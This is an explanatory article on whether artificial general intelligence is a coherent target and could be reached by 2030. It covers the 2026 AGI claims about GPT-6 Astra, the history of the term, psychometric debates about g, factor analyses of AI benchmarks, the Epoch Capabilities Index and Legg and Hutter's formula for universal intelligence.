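# Whether artificial general intelligence can be reached between 2027 and 2030, and whether it is a coherent target

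## What AGI means and what has been claimed for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike older programs that could do only one thing, such as play chess or filter spam. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both aim to build it, and the hope of reaching it has influenced very large investments in chips and data centres. Researchers have never agreed on one definition or test. For a long time this mattered little, because every system fell far short of almost any definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told TRT World in 2024 that the differences between definitions had begun to matter as the technology came closer.

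### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold.

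Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. In the full post, which appears in ASCII's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026), he mentions the roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI used to train Astra and the 400,000 due to come online next, but gives no reason for calling the model AGI.

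Objections came within hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the methods behind such models, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He plainly does, since Nvidia sells AI chips, which is a reason for caution about the claim but not an argument against it. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had asked GPT-5.6 to move some old playlists from iTunes to Spotify, and it succeeded only after three hours of supervision. This is little evidence about Astra, which is a different model. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the question itself because he denies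 that general intelligence exists.

OpenAI's leaders did not agree either. The Chinese site Huxiu, in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), counted three answers from three executives in about ten days. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI was not quite there but would have an internal system he would call AGI before the end of 2026. Mark Chen, who heads research, estimated that the company was 80% of the way there. Brockman then announced the new era. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, found no definition, test or threshold in either Brockman's or Huang's statements.

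### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Astra comes from a line of large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers first train to predict the next word of a text. After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. Predicting well requires more than grammar, so a model that reliably completes sentences about chemistry must have learned some chemistry. Engineers then train the model further to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools.

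Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that text prediction differs from other specialised tasks because people can ask a model that has mastered language to do an open-ended range of things. Musser points out that human minds work differently, since people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

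An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model receives the current state of the work and chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result becomes input for the next step. Many agents also write notes to themselves, a crude form of memory that Brockman says has worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. Earlier agents mostly needed a purpose-built connector for each program, but Astra can operate software through the screen, as a person does. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also booking a tennis court. Huxiu cautions that OpenAI edited the clips, shortening one operation from 2 minutes 54 seconds to 15 seconds.

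A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems and measure progress, but the scores need careful reading. The technical set-up around a model can change its score a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, Astra scored 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with another. When a person passes a bar exam, we infer a good deal about what else that person can do, but Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute warned in TRT World that the same inference may fail for a machine with the same score.

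### Where the term came from

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build machines with the full range of human intelligence. Over the following decades, the term "AI" came to cover chess programs, spam filters and telephone menus, and people who still had the original goal had no separate term for it.

*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence". In the paper, Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could start a new arms race, because a country whose rival had fully automated its weapons production could not safely wait. He defined the technology by its ability to replace human brains in tasks ranging from managing a mine or a factory to flying an aircraft or planning a battle, and did not require it to resemble the brain or be conscious.

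Hardly anyone noticed the phrase, and a second group came up with it independently. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broad, human-level AI. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he thought the working title, "Real AI", was too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

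The editors wanted to distinguish their subject from narrow AI, meaning programs that handle one kind of problem. "Strong AI" was already in use, but it implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed unfair given how well Deep Blue played chess. Philosophers also used the term for the separate idea that a system really has a mind if it behaves as if it has one. Another attraction of "general" was that it recalled the g factor, which accounts statistically for the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel still had reservations about the word, writing that "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general" and that some systems are merely more general than others.

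The new name also made it somewhat safer for researchers to show an interest in human-level AI. In Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel recalls that many had kept this interest quiet to protect their reputations. Some of them discussed it openly at a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and at a first full conference in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel kept the meetings neutral about methods, and he admits that he also hoped to attract money and collaborators for his own projects. The community still had no agreed measure of AGI. By then, Legg had helped collect more than 70 definitions of intelligence from the scientific literature.

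### Breadth, human level and paid work

People now use "AGI" for at least three properties: breadth of ability, human-level performance, and the capacity to take over human work. A system can have one of these without the others.

Goertzel and Pennachin emphasized breadth. They described systems with some self-understanding and autonomy that solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve new ones they did not know about when they were created. If breadth is the criterion, skill is a separate question. The first large language models were general although barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued on these grounds in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, since the models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees. He thinks a truly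 intelligent system should be more compact than a person and learn better from far less text, whereas current models are trained on most of the internet.

Most readers probably take AGI to mean human-level performance. One widely cited definition requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". This raises the question of which human to compare against, and on which tasks. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to make the standard concrete with ten tasks. These include laughing at the right moments in a film, which nearly all adults can do, and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few can. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence, which seems fair at least for the screenplay.

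The third property is economic. OpenAI relies on it in its charter, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The main terms need to be defined before anyone can test a system against this, even though it looks easier to check than a claim about minds. "Most" could refer to jobs, tasks, hours or wages, and the result depends heavily on whether physical work counts. "Outperform" could mean better or merely cheaper. The standard also changes as machines improve. When they take over a task, its price tends to fall, so the work that people still do makes up a larger share of what is economically valuable. OpenAI has also used a different definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The two definitions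 are not equivalent, because a machine could be smarter than most people and still lack the autonomy to do a job.

For some years a great deal of money depended on the meaning of AGI. According to Huxiu's history of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, yet the contract never clearly defined the term. In 2023 the two companies added a financial trigger, reportedly profits of around $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. In April 2026 they replaced these triggers with fixed dates, so Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 and its share of revenue to 2030 whatever OpenAI announces. Bostrom had joked in 2024 that AGI was, for practical purposes, the level of intelligence at which OpenAI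 chose to end its obligations to Microsoft. The term no longer had that legal force by the time Brockman spoke, and he told reporters that it was now more of a mission concept or a spiritual one.

### Superintelligence and consciousness

Much of the public argument about AGI concerns two other ideas. One is superintelligence, which Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from scientific creativity to social skills. An AGI in the human-level sense only has to match people in general. The early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence because they saw no reason why human ability should be a ceiling; Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". But this is a prediction, and a system could meet any of the definitions of AGI above without being superintelligent.

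AGI is also distinct from consciousness, which is the capacity to have experiences. The definitions of AGI in this debate cover what a system can do, and Gubrud's explicitly set consciousness aside. Agüera y Arcas observes that many people who now say "AGI" mean either superintelligence or something like having a soul. This helps explain why two people can look at the same model and disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

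### Coherence and the date

Whether AGI is a coherent target and whether anyone can reach it by 2030 are separate questions. The target is coherent if the term is definite enough that people who now disagree could settle the matter by examining a system. Forecasters usually go straight to the date, and Huang's own statements show why that does not work.

In 2024 Huang predicted that within five years AI would do well on every test people could devise, which points to 2029. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about a different standard for AGI, which Fortune (2026) calls very unusual: whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI by this standard already existed. According to R&D World, he had in mind an agent that makes a briefly popular app, worth a billion dollars before it "kind of dies away". He then put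 the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at 0%.

In one conversation, about the same agents, Huang judged that AI had already passed one test of building a company and had no chance of passing another. A forecast of AGI by 2030 could use either test, the charter's "most economically valuable work", or the breadth that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig found in the models of 2023. No evidence about AI progress can count for or against the forecast until the forecaster says which of these standards it uses.

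## Whether intelligence is a single capacity

AGI would be easier to forecast if intelligence were a single capacity. Human level would then be a point on one scale, and forecasters could measure how fast AI was approaching it. If intelligence is instead a collection of separate abilities, a system can pass human level on some and stay far below it on others, and its average progress is a poor guide to when it will reach human level on the rest. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about whether human intelligence is a single capacity. AI researchers now apply the statistical methods from that debate to benchmark scores, and they have the same difficulty interpreting the results.

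### Spearman's single factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they show no such tendency. Psychologists have since found positive correlations between nearly all mental tests, in many populations. They often summarise a table of correlations with its first principal component, the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this component typically captures 40–60% of the variation.

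Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on one general ability, g, and on something specific to that test. In his model, a person's score is

score = λ × g + s

The loading λ measures how strongly the test depends on g, and s is the part of the score specific to that test, including luck on the day. Scores and g are standardized to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another. Two tests therefore share only g, so their correlation is the product of their loadings, λ₁ × λ₂.

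If four tests, A, B, C and D, have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, then A and B correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and C and D at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that comes from g, which is 64% for A and 25% for D. The model can be checked against real scores, because when four tests are split into two pairs, the product of the two correlations should be the same for every pairing. In this example, 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. Spearman found that real scores came close to this pattern and took it as evidence for g.

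### Thomson's rival model

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can appear without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small, independent abilities, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Each test uses a random subset of them, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in that subset. Test A uses 64% of the abilities, B 49%, C 36% and D 25%.

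Tests correlate in this model because they happen to use some of the same abilities. Test A uses 6,400 abilities and test B uses 4,900. Since A covers 64% of all the abilities, it should cover about 64% of those in B, or 3,136. The correlation is the number of shared abilities divided by the square root of the product of the two totals, which gives 3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56. For any two tests that use fractions p₁ and p₂ of the abilities, the correlation is √(p₁ × p₂). This equals Spearman's λ₁ × λ₂ when each fraction is the square of that test's loading, as it is here.

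| Tests | Spearman: product of loadings | Thomson: shared abilities | Correlation in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 × 0.7 | 3,136 | 0.56 |
| A and C | 0.8 × 0.6 | 2,304 | 0.48 |
| A and D | 0.8 × 0.5 | 1,600 | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.7 × 0.6 | 1,764 | 0.42 |
| B and D | 0.7 × 0.5 | 1,225 | 0.35 |
| C and D | 0.6 × 0.5 | 900 | 0.30 |

The overlap varies by chance, but with so many abilities the typical deviation would change the correlation between A and B by only about 0.004. The models predict the same table of correlations, so testing more people would not help to choose between them. Even if the mind consists of thousands of unrelated abilities, the table's first principal component accounts for about 57% of the variation, well within the usual range for real tests. This doesn't make Thomson's picture of the mind correct, but it does mean that anyone who believes in a single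 capacity needs evidence beyond the correlations.

### Later accounts of g

The g factor is useful whichever model is right. As Krakauer notes, g scores from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95, and g predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. Thomson's model can also fit these findings, because a person's g score would roughly measure how many of the small abilities were strong, and most jobs draw on many of them. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical summary, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes the correlations. Spearman thought of that capacity as a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have proposed neural efficiency or a particular network of brain areas.

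Han van der Maas and colleagues suggested a different cause in 2006, which they called mutualism. Abilities start out independent and then help one another grow. A child with a larger vocabulary gets more out of a mathematics lesson, for example, and practice at following an argument makes reading easier. In the simplest case there are two abilities, whose eventual levels x₁ and x₂ depend on separate limits K₁ and K₂ and on help of strength m from the other ability:

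x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁

If the limits vary independently and by the same amount across children, the final correlation between the two abilities is 2m / (1 + m²), where m is the strength of the help. A strength of 0.3 is enough to produce a correlation of 0.55, almost as high as the one between A and B above, even though no general ability exists at any point in a child's development.

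Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model, except that the overlap is not random. Very different tests all need a few executive processes, such as holding information in mind and keeping attention on the task, as well as processes specific to words, numbers or shapes. The executive processes act as a bottleneck, so a weakness in them lowers scores on nearly everything. For example, someone who loses track of the steps will get a spatial puzzle wrong however good they are at picturing shapes. Spearman also held that most tests share something, but in this theory it is several processes, none of which is g.

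The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model describes which test scores cluster together but doesn't explain why. It grew out of Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, which they have already learned. John Carroll later surveyed factor-analytic studies and put g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as these two in the middle and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Researchers have since used the hierarchy to score AI systems. Any of the mechanisms above could explain the hierarchy's top level. The middle level matters as much for AGI, because two people with the same g can differ considerably in their broad abilities.

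### Differences between people and parts of a mind

Brain damage can remove one ability and leave others largely intact. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The men had great trouble with sentences in which only the grammar shows who did what to whom, but they could do calculations in which the order of the numbers matters in a similar way. In adults, therefore, language and at least some kinds of reasoning depend on partly different brain systems. Someone who believes in g can reply that the damage destroyed abilities specific to language and spared general ability. The evidence is thus stronger against treating language and thought as one capacity than against g.

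Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities. If so, the divisions in a human brain need not carry over to a model. But the lack of a clean separation doesn't show that a model has a single capacity, because it could also result from thousands of small skills tangled together.

The brain-damage cases are compatible with Spearman's correlations because factor analysis describes how people differ, which need not match how any one mind works. If everyone had the same working memory, it would cause no variation in scores and so would not contribute to any factor, although nobody could do long division without it. Conversely, schooling, nutrition and health can produce a common factor by raising many scores at once, even though they are not parts of the mind.

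A correlation across people can even reverse within one person. In a group of typists, the faster ones usually make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one of them who tries to type faster will make more. A factor analysis of the group would find a strong "typing ability" that combines speed and accuracy, but this factor would not predict what happens when a single typist speeds up. For the same reason, even a perfectly reliable g in people would not show that engineers could create general intelligence by finding and enlarging one mechanism, or that a machine's abilities would have to improve together.

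### Factor analyses of AI benchmarks

Researchers apply these methods to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. The early results conflicted. Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied 29 language models and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They identified three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić (2023) found only one, which accounted for 85% of the variation among 1,232 models on a public leaderboard. The result from Ruan and colleagues (2024) was in between. Their first component captured about 80% of the variation, and three components together captured about 97%. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method for rating the demands of AI tasks, attributes the conflict between Burnell's and Ilić's results partly to the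 choice of tests. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and AI benchmarks have no comparable coverage.

Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They thought it was better called "achievement" than "intelligence", because the scores resembled crystallised knowledge and offered little evidence of fluid reasoning. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single factor on the leaderboard of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, though two knowledge-heavy benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, correlated with each other more than that factor could explain. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75%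 of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

These shares are higher than the 40–60% usual for people, but they do not mean that AI has a more unified intelligence. A correlation depends on how widely the subjects differ. In a group ranging from toddlers to professors, almost every test would correlate strongly with every other. Samples of AI models often have a similarly wide range because they combine weak early models with much stronger recent ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns that "models separated by years differ on almost any task", which raises the correlations.

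Krakauer measured how much release dates contribute to the common factor. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 of which had results on all five of his core benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. He then fitted a straight-line trend to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77%. Release dates therefore explain part of the common factor but not most of it, although 19 models is a small sample and the adjustment doesn't account for differences in size between models released in the same month.

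After removing the first component, Krakauer found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that gains in one kind of ability come at the expense of another, but the method itself produces nearly that average. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Any five quantities that add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −0.25. It is more informative that competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code. Even this is tentative, because when he compared the data with randomly shuffled scores, he found no statistically reliable second component.

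Krakauer also claims that the general factor has weakened as developers specialise. Its share of the variance was 92% among seven models from the year to March 2024 and 77% among seven from the following six months. Fourteen models are too few to establish a decline, and the figure of 64% for later releases comes from only four models and a smaller set of benchmarks. Scores on the older benchmarks were also nearing their ceilings, which may have lowered the share by leaving less variation to correlate. A stronger reason for doubt is that the factor changes with the choice of tests. The coding benchmark HumanEval had a weight of 0.45 in his five-benchmark analysis and 0.20 once he added a sixth, though that left only nine models. Human g is much more stable across different sets of tests.

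The largest of these studies, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covers more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Many of the models are modified copies or mixtures of a few base models, so they are not independent, and the analysis tries to correct for this. The researchers compared six possible structures and chose one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to that benchmark, because it predicted unseen answers well and was easy to interpret. The general factor closely followed model size, measured by the number of adjustable parameters. The benchmark-specific factors had little or no reliable relationship with size, except the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge.

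The results for post-training, the stage that follows text prediction, were more mixed. Models with the chat format associated with instruction training scored much higher on the factor for following instructions, but lower on the factor for "soft reasoning", which involves puzzles such as working out the culprit in a murder mystery. They also scored slightly lower on the general factor. Different people had trained these models in different ways, so the comparison cannot prove that post-training caused the differences. Still, the differences would be unexpected if a single capacity governed every score.

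### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts the common factor to practical use. Developers rarely test an old model on new benchmarks or a new model on old ones. When Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the index, they had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Their solution comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m gets a capability C, each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

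expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. The slope determines how fast its expected score rises towards 100% as C moves above D, or falls towards 0% as C moves below D. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty, but worse at separating models far above or below it.

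A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that together best match all the observed scores. If two models were never tested on the same benchmark, the calculation can still compare them through other models that were tested on both benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found a single best-fitting set of values, whereas Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. A model is included only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. The calculation uses no data on release date, developer or computing power.

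The scores don't determine the scale, because predictions would stay the same if we added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A model at 174 should score about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI, so a stronger model could score hardly any higher on ARC-AGI.

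Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. That depends on the formula, since a different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. The ordering of models is therefore more reliable than the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the spacing problem to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130.

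The index also has no point that corresponds to human level. It gives each benchmark a single difficulty, so people could be placed on it only if they found the same benchmarks hard, in the same order, as models do. But some tasks that nearly everyone finds easy are hard for AI, and many people would score close to zero on a mathematics exam that current models pass.

Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot fully capture a model's abilities, but they used one because it was the simplest option and works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, their formula accounted for 81% of the variation in scores on average. But its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

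Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns across the whole dataset. The first component gave positive and fairly similar weights to the benchmarks that mattered most. It captured about half of the variation, less than in the studies above, but on a wider range of benchmarks. The second component was high for models that did well at operating computers and other agent tasks but relatively badly at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The second component was only borderline significant against random data, and Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from similar models, so the exact weights are unreliable. But the pattern matches the errors that Ho and colleagues found and Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

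### Why AI scores rise together

The same article describes two worlds that could produce these results, with much the same benchmark scores in each. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all.

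Differences in budget alone can produce a strong common factor, as an invented example shows. Suppose that five benchmarks each test 100 skills, that no skill appears in two benchmarks, and that learning one skill never helps with another. The fraction of all the skills that a model has learned depends only on its developer's budget, and the models are spread evenly from 30% for the cheapest to 80% for the most expensive. A model that has learned 80% of the skills will score about 80% on every benchmark. Any two benchmarks will correlate at about 0.90, and the first component will capture about 92% of the variation, slightly more than in Krakauer's data. This happens without the overlap that Thomson's tests needed.

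Real models also differ greatly in scale, which probably accounts for much of the common factor. Hardy and colleagues linked about 40% of the variation in scores to model size. The factor reflects more than size, however, because the organisation or person that submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation, compared with 4% for the model's architecture. Hardy and colleagues suggest that the submitter's effect reflects unrecorded differences in data, computing power and training methods.

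Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, which Krakauer lists as a possible cause of the correlations. Data that every model had learned from equally could not explain why some models score higher than others, just as a working memory identical in everyone could not explain differences in human test scores. But because internet text contains mathematics, code, history and law together, a model that learns more of it improves at all of them in similar proportions. If one developer trained only on legal documents and another only on chess games, the common factor would probably shrink or disappear.

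Shared targets have a similar effect, because developers train for the benchmarks they know their customers and rivals look at. Human test-takers rarely have this problem to the same degree. Claudiness is some evidence that targets matter, since scores diverge a little where one company's priorities differ from the rest. Epoch AI thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence for the contingent world. If one underlying ability determined performance in every industry, developers would have less reason to pay for separate practice in each. The spending is not conclusive, because specialised practice might also improve other abilities.

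There is also good evidence that some learning transfers. Early large language models learned to predict loosely filtered web text and then beat specialised systems at a range of language tasks. Targets shared between benchmarks cannot easily explain this. Epoch AI has also found that benchmarks from different categories correlate almost as strongly (median 0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (median 0.79). This is consistent with a broad ability, but also with the example of separate skills and unequal budgets. Transfer between tasks does not require a single capacity either, because in mutualism abilities help one another without any of them being general.

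An experiment could separate these explanations better than more correlations. Researchers could train copies of one model on different subjects and measure how the abilities each copy did not practise change. Psychologists can do very little of this with people. Epoch AI suggests an easier test: find an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what data the models were trained on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the published ones may be a biased sample.

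The answer matters more for some definitions of AGI than for others. Epoch AI doubts that the number of tasks developers can train for is limited in principle, and expects broad improvement to continue even in the contingent world as long as funding does. That could be enough to meet OpenAI's charter definition, since developers can list most economically valuable work and collect examples of it. It would help much less with Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, which requires a system to learn to solve unforeseen problems, because developers can't collect training data for those problems in advance.

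## Formal definitions of general intelligence and their limits

Goertzel and Pennachin's definition of AGI doesn't specify which unforeseen problems a system must learn to solve, or how well. Several researchers have tried to settle this by writing the definition as a formula, which requires choosing which problems matter and how much each one does. Most of the disagreement is about those choices.

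### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, developed the best-known formula for intelligence with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses various expert definitions into the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, a dog or a program. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action.

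In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins it is best to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, test or problem fits this form. Their formula for the universal intelligence of an agent is

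Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate (including ones that involve chance) and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
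- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop, while a trillion random digits almost always need a program about as long as the digits themselves.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

E contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests reward the same preference. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next.

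The formula ranks some simple cases as we would expect. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. Even a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest score. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. Legg and Hutter accept this because they wanted a sound definition before a practical test.

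Υ sets no threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would fall on the scale, and they suggest that the human brain, which is specialised for human senses, might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. The weights also make complex environments almost irrelevant. If a hospital takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple game, its weight is 2^1000 times smaller, so a system that learned to run hospitals would barely raise its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify these weights. The razor is a rule about which explanation to believe, and it does not imply that success in simple environments matters more.

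### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter fix the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. On one machine, A takes 1 bit to describe and B takes 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Another machine has a built-in shortcut for B but not for A, so B takes 1 bit and A takes 3, and the weights swap.

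| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score with A at 1/2 and B at 1/8 | Score with A at 1/8 and B at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

Agent 1 is more intelligent on the first machine and agent 2 on the second, although both behave as before. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change, but note that switching machines changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. K is an exponent in the weights, however, so even a 100-bit constant can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

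*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter take any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing, and choose a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. With these weights, AIXI follows the rule for as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and therefore never finds out whether the threat is real. A system that only makes predictions can recover from bad starting weights because the evidence arrives whatever it predicts, whereas an agent sees the consequences only of the actions it takes.

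This version of AIXI can score as close as we like to the lowest possible value on an ordinary reference machine. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score as close as we like to the highest if the reference machine is chosen to favor it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

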